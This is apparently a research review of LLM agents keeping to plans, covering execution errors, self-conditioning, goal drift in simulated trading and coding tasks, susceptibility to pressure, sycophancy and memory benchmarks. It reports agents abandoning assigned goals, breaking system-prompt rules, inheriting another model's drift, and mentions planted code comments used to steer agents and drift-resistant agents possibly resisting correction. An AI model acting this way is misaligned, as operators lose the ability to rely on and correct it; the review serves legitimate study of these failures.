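The plans had only three subgoals on average. An agent with a 73 per cent chance of completing each subgoal would finish about 39 per cent of three-subgoal plans. The 38.5 per cent figure is approximate because a model judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal, and the researchers agreed with 41 of the 50 judgements they checked.

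The errors look like trouble using web pages, not like giving in to temptation. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it went directly to a web address, the page did not exist about a third of the time. One agent had to filter for a company's safety department and instead clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

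In another part of the study, agents wrote their own plans and could revise them once after failing. By then they had tried the website and knew more about what would work. Most improved substantially, although their revised plans were less like the human ones.

An agent with a good plan can still fail because a website behaves unexpectedly, so *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task with no surprises. Models were given a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task tested only execution, because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge. Almost every model was near perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, though, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than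 half of its runs by turn 15.

Small error rates add up quickly, as in the marshmallow test. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a success rate of s = 0.5, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the length of task it can complete about tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693.

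The models' accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but the models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of errors.

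Larger models without thinking were still susceptible to self-conditioning. The Qwen3 thinking models were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Deleting older turns from the context helped models without thinking, while telling models to check their own work gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, though the mistaken step is harder to identify in those runs.

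Self-conditioning, in which an agent copies its own earlier actions, could widen the gap between plan and execution without any change in the agent's preferences. It cannot have caused an agent to eat in the marshmallow test, because eating ends the run, so an agent that is still deciding has only ever waited. If anything, copying that record should make it more likely to keep waiting. But when an agent can spend from a budget many times, one early purchase could make the next more likely.

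### Reasoning one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure arises when agents choose actions, before they execute them. They argue that an agent reasoning step by step follows a greedy policy. In each situation s, it takes the action a with the highest score û(s, a), which reflects how good the action looks now and may leave out its later consequences.

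An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action without looking ahead can provably do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action *a* above action *b*, there is always a possible task in which *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads, one step later, to a reward of any size. The agent takes *a* and gets nothing, though looking one step ahead would have found the reward.

The proof is about the worst case and doesn't show how often such tasks arise. It also assumes that reasoning is a fixed score that ignores the future. That assumption doesn't fit a model that writes "if I buy the monitor, I won't be able to afford the workstation", because this reasoning already takes a later purchase into account.

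The experiments are therefore more informative. The agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers gave them a part of the network that was certain to contain a correct path, and set traps, which were links that scored well at the first step but led away from the answer. They compared four ways of choosing:

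| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Several best-looking paths kept open | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Keeping several paths open did not help the agent avoid traps, because it still ranked the paths by how each step looked at the time. When the researchers chose the first step for the agents, all the methods performed equally well after a correct step and all failed after a trap. So most of the difference between the methods came from the first decision.

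Wang and colleagues propose FLARE as a remedy. The agent simulates sequences of actions, usually three steps long, and a model compares the outcomes. The program credits each outcome to the actions that produced it. The agent then takes only the best first action and plans again from the new situation. On ALFWorld, FLARE raised the success rate of a ReAct agent from 61.3 to 77.8 per cent. A similar search that committed the agent to the whole path reached 73.5 per cent, so looking ahead worked better when the agent could still change course, which a commitment device is meant to prevent.

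An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, scored 77.4 per cent when it reasoned before acting. It almost matched FLARE's score, even though it used no separate search. This weakens the claim that agents need an explicit planning mechanism. Models may learn to look ahead in their own reasoning.

This short-sightedness can be mistaken for present bias. When someone asks for a plan at step 0, neither the 100 nor the 120 is available, so the agent compares the two and says it will wait. At step 10, the agent is only choosing its next action. It takes the 100 because that looks productive, while waiting looks like doing nothing.

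The two agents would respond differently to looking further ahead. A present-biased agent already takes the 120 into account but discounts it, so working out both outcomes again should not change its choice. A short-sighted agent should wait once it has followed both options to the end. It should also make fewer mistakes when the later reward is easy to see. The marshmallow prompts stated both rewards and the time left, so they required very little look-ahead, and most agents waited. The office agent may have to read a catalogue and do some arithmetic before it can work out that saving the budget is worthwhile.

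### Do these failures apply to leading models?

Most of these results come from small or old models. Oota and colleagues mainly used small models, as did Aghzal and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Failure rates also vary widely between models. In another test by Sinha and colleagues, which let models reason before answering, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

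METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the horizon of leading models was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. Suppose that a model's horizon on software tasks has grown to 27 hours.

If failures arrive at a constant rate, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time must get through each hour of work about 97.5 per cent of the time. An agent that fails to complete most three-part plans could not do this, so the high error rates in the web study would be a poor guide to how such a model handles software tasks. Self-conditioning may also matter less now that leading models reason before they act, although the only evidence that thinking prevents it comes from the Qwen3 family. Long tasks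 still leave plenty of room for error, because at the same constant failure rate the 27-hour model would reach 90 per cent success only on tasks of about four hours or less.

A long time horizon doesn't show that an agent keeps to its plans, however. METR counts finished tasks, so an agent that abandons its plan in the second hour and succeeds by another route scores as well as one that followed its plan throughout. Among the small models, Qwen completed more ALFWorld tasks than DeepSeek when both had plans in their contexts, but it kept slightly fewer of its plans in order. A time horizon doesn't measure patience either, because an agent can complete 27 hours of work without having to turn down a smaller reward in the third hour.

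## Do an agent's goals and patience change as its context grows?

During a long task, an agent's context fills with tool results, messages and its own earlier actions, and its goal may drift as a result. Goal drift and present bias can both make an agent depart from its plan, but under different conditions. Drift should grow with the context even when no reward is immediately available, whereas present bias should appear when a reward becomes immediate, even if the context is only a few lines long. If the office agent spends Tuesday reading catalogues and drops the workstation from its plan before either item is available, present bias cannot be the reason.

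The main experiments on drift test only the first prediction, because their agents choose between competing goals rather than between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The results can show whether a growing context changes what an agent pursues, but not how much an immediate reward would add to that change.

### A simulated fund with two goals

In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a language model the portfolio manager of a fictional investment fund. Each step was one quarter. The agent received a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it had tools for looking up emissions, buying and selling stocks, and checking its portfolio. The system prompt, at the start of the context, gave it one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. In a typical quarter, the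 high-emission stocks had growth forecasts of 8 to 11 per cent and the low-emission ones less than 2 per cent, so no purchase served both goals.

Over 30 quarters, the agent in the pressure condition also read emails and articles arguing for the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that low returns were hurting retirees. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal, but the most effective ones suggested that doing so could help someone. Once the agent began to drift, it read articles praising the new direction.

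The main score compares φ, the share of the available budget that the agent spends on stocks that suit its goal, with the same share in a baseline run without pressure:

drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test).

An agent that spends 80 per cent of its budget on suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent in the test scores 0.2. Unspent money also counts against the agent, so an agent patiently saving for a better stock would appear to be drifting.

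With a prompt that only stated the goal, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared.

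The high scores probably overstate drift because the baseline runs always used the more emphatic prompt, so the comparison mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of weaker wording. An agent with the plain prompt might give emissions some weight from the first quarter onward, in which case it has not drifted.

### Saving first, then switching

In another condition, which is closer to saving for a later purpose, the agent's final goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion. It then had to switch immediately to buying low-emission stocks with new money and selling high-emission ones. Nobody told the agent when the fund had passed the threshold, so it had to keep checking. The researchers had decided in advance that this would happen after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters, and they scored the ten quarters that followed.

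A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio is still in high-emission stocks, compared with the baseline run. All the agents had the emphatic prompt. The longest first phase averaged about 91,000 tokens, and some complete runs exceeded 100,000.

| Model | Tokens in the 64-quarter first phase | Behaviour after the switch was due |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86,189 | No drift through action in 240 runs; slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions |
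| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 115,340 | Without pressure, bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones |
| GPT-4o | 92,197 | Without pressure, drifted more than Haiku on both scores after 32 and 64 quarters |
| GPT-4o mini | 69,583 | Drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure |

Drift grew with the length of the first phase, even without pressure or an immediate reward. Adding pressure towards profit made it worse.

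These failures are the opposite of impatience, because the drifting agents kept accumulating after they should have used the money for its purpose, whereas a present-biased saver spends it too early. The experiment could not have detected an agent that gave in early, because the researchers reran the first phase until the agent finished it with more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in high-growth stocks. They also kept only one such history for each model and continued it 20 times, so the results provide little evidence about how much drift varies between histories.

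Forgetting the instructions does not fully explain the drift either. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. In one run, after 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases and then wrote that it was in "pure performance maximization mode". Stated goals generally matched behaviour, so asking the agents about their current goal would have revealed much of the drift in this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini stated one in most runs under pressure.

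### What in the context causes drift?

Arike and colleagues replaced parts of the context to find out which ones affected drift. In one test, they erased the first phase from the context but left the portfolio as it was, much like the fresh-context control described earlier. Drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase, so the growing portfolio had not caused the increase.

The amount of text also explains little of the drift. When a single repeated token filled the space of the first phase, drift was much lower than after a real history, except in Haiku's failures to sell. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They conclude that the main cause is pattern-matching, in which a model continues the kind of behaviour already in its context.

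The explanation is plausible, but this test supports it only weakly, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent that copied the random strings would buy nothing, and buying nothing counts as drift. The result therefore shows that copying can stop an agent from working, but not that agents copy goals. The researchers also checked whether each model's drift in this test correlated with its original drift. With five phase lengths per model, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one of the six they could calculate did. Anything that increases with phase length would correlate positively with the original drift anyway.

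Pattern-matching resembles the self-conditioning in the running-total task, where a record of wrong answers led to more wrong answers. But the fund agent's earlier purchases were correct when it made them, so a record of carrying out the first half of a plan may make the second half harder to begin. Copying its own record should help the office agent while it is saving, as in the marshmallow test, but it might have more trouble on Friday, when it has to spend.

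Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase, and Sonnet showed some drift through action when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but later work found much clearer effects.

### Drift from another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulated fund. They scored agents from 0, when all the money serves the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it serves the other goal. The score is based on the current portfolio rather than the total of past purchases, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

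With profit as the goal, all seven newer variants kept drift scores close to 0 through 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Each continued it for ten quarters, with the original profit goal still in the system prompt. In another test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters with low emissions as the goal and ten more after the goal switched to profit, and then a newer model took over. In a third, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

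| Model | Returned to 0 after a drifting run | Returned to 0 after a 32-quarter first phase | Adopted the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, adopted the drift | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Usually |
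| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No, adopted the drift | Not consistently | No |

Many of the models that failed to recover had identified the right goal. They spent each new budget on high-growth stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. In a goal-switching run with no change of model, Qwen3-235B wrote that two of its old holdings were "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had told it to sell. This is a gap between plan and execution, but neither option was more immediate than the other.

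Some of the drift may come from misunderstanding the task. Menon and colleagues' prompt included a sentence saying that the agent should also reallocate its existing investments. GPT-5 mini consistently recovered from a drifting history with that sentence in the prompt, but could not fully recover without it. The other models changed less.

Recovery also depends on the task. In a second task, ordering the queue in a hospital emergency room, most of the agents recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) also found large differences between models in whether they continue a record of harmful actions, and that most do so when instructed to stay consistent with the record.

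Inherited drift could affect anyone who has a cheaper model start a task and a better one finish it. The better model may be reliable when it starts from an empty context but much less reliable when it takes over the cheaper model's work.

### Does drift keep growing?

The trading experiments vary the length of the history but use only one kind of task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 programming requests in random order, so later requests were no harder on average than earlier ones. The system prompt set a rule that favoured one value over another. In one case, the agent had to make a payment service run faster by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs.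 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

When the researchers reversed the values, so that the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift. A growing context was therefore not enough to cause the drift by itself. The agent's training probably made it more receptive to arguments for security, and it read more of those arguments with every request. In another case, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke a rule more often over time without any such comments. But a second measure, limited to deliberate violations, did not show the same pattern, so the violations may have been mistakes.

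Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) analyzed conversations with many turns and found that the models' divergence settled around a stable level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal lowered it. Extrapolating a rise over 12 requests, or over 64 quarters, in a straight line to a run of several million tokens would be a mistake.

### Patience within a conversation

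If context can change which goal an agent pursues, it might also change how steeply the agent discounts future rewards. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested this by giving the 27-question Kirby questionnaire to seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model completed the questionnaire 30 times per condition. All seven were patient at baseline, with median discount rates (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006.

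In the paired design, a model answered the whole questionnaire, received a message telling it to imagine it was under pressure, and then answered again in the same conversation. The first set of answers is the baseline for the second. Other conversations opened with either the pressure message or a story about repeated failure and criticism that did not use the word "pressure".

| Comparison | Change in k | 95% interval |
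|---|---|---|
| Failure story in a fresh conversation, against baseline | × 1.4 | 1.12 to 1.75 |
| The same, without same-letter answers | × 1.1 | 0.93 to 1.32 |
| Pressure message in a fresh conversation, against baseline | × 2.8 | 2.21 to 3.56 |
| Pressure message after a first set of answers, against those answers | × 12.6 | 9.73 to 16.56 |
| Pressure message after a first set of answers, against the same message in a fresh conversation | × 4.5 | 3.51 to 5.72 |

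Of the 209 usable pairs, 87 per cent moved towards the immediate payments and 1.4 per cent moved away from them. The first answers were no different from those in the separate baseline conversations, so the change came with the second message.

A rise of this size could easily reverse a planned choice. With a k of 0.002 per day, $120 in 30 days is worth about $113 now, so a model would choose it over $100 today. After a 12.6-fold rise in k, the $120 is worth only $68, so the model would take the $100. In Halevy's terms, this reversal is a failure of time invariance. It is not evidence of present bias, because the smaller payment was immediate both times.

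In fresh conversations, the pressure message made Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus less patient but did not change the patience of GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet, so the average of 2.8 describes neither group well.

Sometimes a model answers "A" to all 27 questions, or "B" to all of them, apparently without comparing the payments. Ozer and Nti put the immediate payment under A in half of the questionnaires and under B in the other half, so these same-letter answers should split evenly between complete impatience and complete patience. But their effects on k do not cancel out, because the questionnaire can only yield a k between 0.00016 and 0.25, and patient models are already near the bottom of that range. For a model with a k of 0.0016, choosing every immediate payment multiplies k by about 156, while choosing every delayed payment only divides it by 10. If the model gave same-letter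 answers in a tenth of its questionnaires, its average k on the logarithmic scale used in the study would rise by about 15 per cent.

When Ozer and Nti removed the same-letter answers, most of the effect of the failure story disappeared, and the remainder was not statistically significant. They report this check only for the failure story, but it would probably not overturn the result for the paired conversations. If the models had simply repeated one letter after the pressure message, at most about half of the pairs should have moved towards the immediate payments, but 87 per cent did.

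### Preference, anchoring or compliance?

Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. They do not think the models had become impatient in any lasting sense. The wording of the message supports their explanation, because it asked for "your honest responses for the same questions", which could suggest that the first answers had not been honest. In a fresh conversation, the model has no earlier answers to correct.

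Having the earlier answers in the conversation made the change between the first and second sets of answers 4.5 times larger. Anchoring, in which an earlier answer pulls later ones towards it, would have kept the two sets close together, as pattern-matching kept the trading agents buying the same kind of stock. The results likely differ because the newest message in these conversations contained a new request, while the trading agents had to change without being told to.

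Compliance with a cue also fits sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. Unlike the questions in those tasks, a choice between hypothetical sums has no correct answer, so there is even less reason for a model to keep its first reply.

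For the same reason, a model whose k changes more is not necessarily more compliant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the influence of a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held that answer. GPT-5.6 may have given the pressure message as much weight as Qwen did but started with a firmer preference.

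The experiment cannot settle the question, because no condition repeated the questionnaire without mentioning pressure. Such a control would show how much of the change comes from being asked twice. A follow-up message that hinted at patience would also help. If it lowered k as readily as the pressure message raised it, compliance would be the better explanation.

Stated attitudes can also shift after repetitive work, even without a request to answer differently. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) describe an experiment they ran with the economist Alex Imas on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 3,680 sessions, the agents summarised a technical document, then answered a survey of political attitudes. In half of the sessions, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Agents in those sessions expressed less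 faith in the social system. For instance, they agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was only 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, though for Sonnet it was 0.6 standard deviations. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference.

The survey had no questions about patience, so it is at most an analogy. The repetitive sessions also produced longer contexts, so the effects of tedium and length are hard to separate. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* notes that the models may have been playing the part of a frustrated worker, much as the marshmallow agents played children. The shift also reached later agents through notes that the overworked ones left for them.

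### Is an agent that never drifts safer?

An agent that drifts is hard to rely on, because a company may watch it follow instructions for ten steps and then leave it alone for several hundred. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the code could steer an agent by planting comments that appeal to values it learned in training. Arike and colleagues worry about agents that turn a means into an end, such as a system that raises money for some purpose and never stops. Their trading agents did this on a small scale, though probably more because of the record of earlier purchases than because of any attachment to profit.

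But drift also limits how long an agent can pursue a bad goal. Menon and colleagues argue that agents currently pose less risk of deception and manipulation because they struggle to hold a goal over long contexts, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. Whether drift is harmful depends on the goal. In their emergency-room task, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition, and news of patients dying put pressure on the agent to abandon that rule. An agent that began to put the sickest people first would score as drifting. Similarly, when GPT-5 mini drifted in the payment service, it wrote code with more security checks than its instructions allowed.

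Resisting pressure and resisting correction apparently need not go together. GPT-5.1 kept its goal through 30 quarters of pressure and recovered from another model's drift, yet it changed course at once when the researchers rewrote its system prompt. Qwen3-235B adopted GPT-4o mini's drift but kept pursuing profit after its own prompt told it to cut emissions. These tests cover only goals given in a prompt. An agent that had learned a bad goal in training would be more dangerous if it could keep to that goal through 100,000 tokens of distraction, and rewriting the prompt might not remove the goal.

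## Does remembering the plan help an agent keep to it?

If an agent's plan can fade as its context grows, writing the plan down might help, depending on why the agent departed from it. Suppose the office agent plans to save for the workstation but buys the monitor on Wednesday. It may have lost the plan, because nothing it read on Wednesday mentioned it. It may have missed the plan, which was in its context but which it didn't consider when it bought the monitor. Or it may have overridden the plan, by considering it and buying the monitor anyway.

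A departure from a plan can be a preference reversal only if the agent overrode the plan. An agent that lost or overlooked its plan may never have compared the monitor with the workstation on Wednesday. The controlled test described earlier avoids this problem by restating both rewards when the choice is due.

An experimenter can often tell the three failures apart by copying the run just before the purchase and asking the copy what it had planned. If the copy can't state the plan, the agent had lost it. If the copy can state it but the original never mentioned the workstation in its reasoning, the agent probably overlooked the plan. The experimenter has to ask a copy because the question would remind the original of its plan.

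### Plans that get lost

Shen and Li (2026) measured what an agent loses when a model repeatedly condenses its history into a short note (*Decision-Sufficient State Representations*). In their text-based cooking games, a scripted explorer visited every room, read the recipe, and then wandered for up to 40 more steps before the cooking began. By then the explorer had seen everything that mattered, such as where the knife was. After each step, a small model (Qwen3-4B) rewrote the note in at most 128 tokens, and the harness discarded the raw text. A second copy of the model, trained to play the game, chose actions using only the note and the current scene.

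The player won 98 per cent of the games when it had the full history, and did equally well with a note of about 47 tokens that the researchers compiled from the true facts. It won at most 17 per cent with notes written by prompted models. A short note can evidently hold all the information the player needs, but the models wrote down the wrong information.

To separate the two problems, let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the player assigns to the correct action. Then

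L(note) − L(history) = [L(hindsight note) − L(history)] + [L(note) − L(hindsight note)].

The hindsight note is the best of eight that the model wrote after seeing the whole history. The left-hand bracket, which measures the loss from having so little space, was close to zero. The right-hand bracket, which Shen and Li call write-time regret, was mostly between 0.5 and 2. A value of 1 means the actual note reduced the correct action's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

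Regret grew with the number of rewrites between seeing a fact and needing it, because a fact is lost if any rewrite omits it. Wandering before reading the recipe did not increase regret in this way, partly because the explorer saw the contents of the rooms again on the way. These results suggest showing the agent its plan at every call, or keeping the plan in a file that later summaries cannot overwrite.

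Telling the model what to keep also helped. One prompt named the important kinds of fact, such as the locations of food and tools. With 256-token notes and the longest delay, the player won 22 per cent of games with this prompt and 2 per cent with an ordinary request for a summary.

### Plans that the agent knows but misses

In psychology, prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment, and retrospective memory is the ability to recall something when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the same dialogues. In one, a user mentions that a cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes that they have arrived. A good assistant reminds them about the cello without being asked. In the matched retrospective test, the dialogue ends with a question about where the cello is.

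Leading models answered the direct questions correctly about 98 per cent of the time in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, but they gave fewer unprompted reminders as the context grew. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave 98 per cent of the reminders in dialogues of about 2,500 tokens and 93 per cent at 40,000 tokens. The figure fell to 78 per cent when the user's last message in the longer dialogues also contained an unrelated request. An agent choosing chairs on Wednesday could overlook its plan for the workstation in the same way.

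GPT-5.2 also reminded users too often. In control dialogues where the danger had passed, for example because the user had already restored a security setting, it stayed silent in only 44 per cent of cases. GPT-4o stayed silent in 83 per cent of them, but gave only 63 per cent of the reminders that users needed, even in short dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 several kinds of memory. With the whole dialogue in its context, the model had scored 60 per cent overall. A system that searched earlier turns for text resembling the latest message scored 52 per cent. The search often failed because a message like "I've arrived" has little in common with a sentence about a cello. A system that always kept important facts in the model's context scored 62 per cent. The model gave 65 per cent of the necessary reminders, up from 55, but correctly stayed silent in 55 per cent of the control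 dialogues, down from 77. Keeping a plan in context may therefore make an agent act on it more often without making it better at judging when to.

### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week for language-model agents. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities, and may also carry out actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. Of the 83 tasks, 26 are due at a certain time, such as emailing the library at 11:50. The other 57 depend on an event, such as bringing a pickup code when a light on the package locker comes on. The agent cannot see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them.

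The score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of due tasks carried out on time, FP the number of actions taken when they were not due, and FN the number of due tasks missed. The table compares an agent without help, one that keeps a to-do list, and one that can switch on periodic reminders to check for changes.

| F1, per cent | No help | To-do list | Optional reminders |
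|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.9 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Mistral Large | 75.3 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral Small | 52.6 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.4 | 51.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 60.0 | 62.8 | 65.1 |

The eight models averaged 65.1 per cent with optional reminders, and GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1. The abstract mistakenly gives 65.1 as GPT-5.4's score and calls it the best. The ranking of reminders above the to-do list is uncertain, because each score comes from a single run and Qwen3-8B's rise to 71.9 accounts for most of the average gain from reminders. Without that model, the to-do list would have the higher average.

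Liu and Gabriel conclude that the agents' main difficulty is calibrating when to act, not simple forgetting. Their totals imply that with optional reminders, the eight models carried out about 398 of 648 due tasks and took 178 wrong actions. With automatic reminders every 30 minutes, they carried out about as many tasks (394) but took 489 wrong actions. The to-do list reduced wrong actions from 199 to 134 but left the number of tasks carried out at about 358.

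Even with optional reminders, the agents missed about 250 due tasks, more than the number of wrong actions. Forgetting probably doesn't explain most of these misses, because the menu names the pending tasks at every step and the agent only has to judge whether one is due. When the cue appeared in the scene, the agents acted on it about 84 per cent of the time. They carried out 55 per cent of the tasks that required checking the clock and 10 per cent of those that required checking another source, such as email. Nearly four in five of the missed tasks required such a check.

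The menu also makes PM-Bench a weak test of whether agents remember intentions unaided. Tasks announced on an earlier day come closest to testing this, and even the best set-up caught only half of them. Agents with the to-do list did slightly worse on these tasks than agents without help (38 against 45 per cent, a difference of four tasks out of 56). The list held only five items and agents had to keep the most urgent, so they may have dropped intentions for later in the week. A plan to save for Friday could be lost from such a list in the same way.

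### Keeping an intention without acting on it

If an agent acts too soon because a note is in plain view, storing the intention separately from the decision to act may help. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a system built on this principle. It records an objective, any condition for acting on it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. The model decides what to do only when something new happens. It then selects the intentions that may be affected, rereads the linked messages and decides whether to act, wait or look for missing information. It can also close the record if the user has withdrawn the objective or somebody has already achieved it.

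In one simulated week, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two rival memory systems retrieved the intention when a related event occurred and proposed calling too early. One of them proposed the call again after the user had cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the intention when the user cancelled.

On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory averaged 73.2 per cent across five models, compared with 47.9 for the same models without added memory and 69.5 for the best rival system. It beat that rival on four of the five models and lost on GLM-4.7. The comparison slightly favours Pro-Memory, because with two Claude models it received feedback from the test's evaluator after each simulated day and the rivals did not. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead over the best rival was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without.

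Bei and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what produced the gain. Discarding every intention as soon as a new event arrived lowered the score by only about 2 points, perhaps because the menu still named the tasks. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by over 8 points and more than doubled its false alarms. In this test, an intention's original wording and conditions seem to matter more than a reminder that it exists.

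However, Pro-Memory might not protect the office agent's budget, because it is designed to help an agent act at the right moment, and on Wednesday the office agent has to refrain from acting. Pro-Memory gives priority to actions the agent proposes, and its final review cannot reject an unrelated action merely because no stored intention supports it. The review might therefore let the agent buy the monitor unless the record stated explicitly that the money was for the workstation. The simulated week doesn't test this kind of restraint either, since no task in it requires the agent to turn down a smaller reward.

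### Does an earlier answer bind the next one?

An agent that sees its Monday answer might stick to it just to be consistent. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this kind of influence in 22 open-weight models. Each model received a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with an answer already filled in as if the model had given it. The model then answered a different question on the same topic. Armstrong compared the second answers after a "Yes" and after a "No", keeping the rest of the conversation identical so that any difference came from that one word.

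The first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in all but one model, and by 71 points in that one. To find the cause, Armstrong recorded each model's internal activity after "Yes" and after "No" and averaged the differences over many questions to get a single direction in the space of the model's activations. Holding the activity along that direction at its usual value, through a band of layers, left at most 17 per cent of the effect in every model. Doing the same with a random direction left most or all of it. The influence therefore depends on a specific internal signal, although suppressing that signal also changed how a few small models answered questions on their own.

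Often the first answer pushed the second one the opposite way. That can be coherent, since someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But coherence cannot explain why a "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions in one model and for only 12 per cent of the same kinds of pairs in another. In the second model, replacing the survey system prompt with a helpful-assistant prompt raised that share to 81 per cent. Seeing an earlier answer evidently affects the next one, but it does not reliably make the two consistent.

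Armstrong never asked a model the same question twice, and none of the questions involved waiting for a reward. Inserting answers could still be a useful control for the 100-or-120 test. An experimenter could write "I will take the 100" into half the contexts and "I will wait for the 120" into the other half. If the agent usually followed whichever plan it found, its consistency would come from the written plan and reveal little about its preferences.

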